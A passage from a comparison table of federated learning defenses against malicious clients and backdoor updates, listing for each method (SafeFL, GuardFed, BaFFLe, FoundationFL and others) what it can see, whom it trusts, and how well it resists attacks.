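|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Readable updates | The server with the updates, and the source of the data | Can resist a malicious majority if the data fit the task |
| SafeFL | Readable models | The server, and most clients from the first rounds onward | Good results with up to 40% malicious clients, but some detection figures are inconsistent |
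| GuardFed | Readable updates, plus real records from the people in the sample | The server with both | Good results on tables with up to 50% malicious clients, but no tests of enlarged updates |
| FL-Auditor and FL-OA | Readable updates, which the auditor also sees | The server and the auditor | Similar to FLTrust for FL-Auditor, while FL-OA's gains come partly from changes to training |
| DiverseFL | Updates and a small raw sample | The protected hardware, and the clients when they submit samples | Can recognise unusual honest clients and devices taken over later, but not false samples |
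| BaFFLe | Updates, which secure aggregation can hide, and votes | Most of the voting clients | Strong results against rare backdoors, but frequent attacks can stop training |
| FoundationFL | Readable updates | The server with the updates, and most clients | Can strengthen the median and trimmed mean, but not against a malicious majority |
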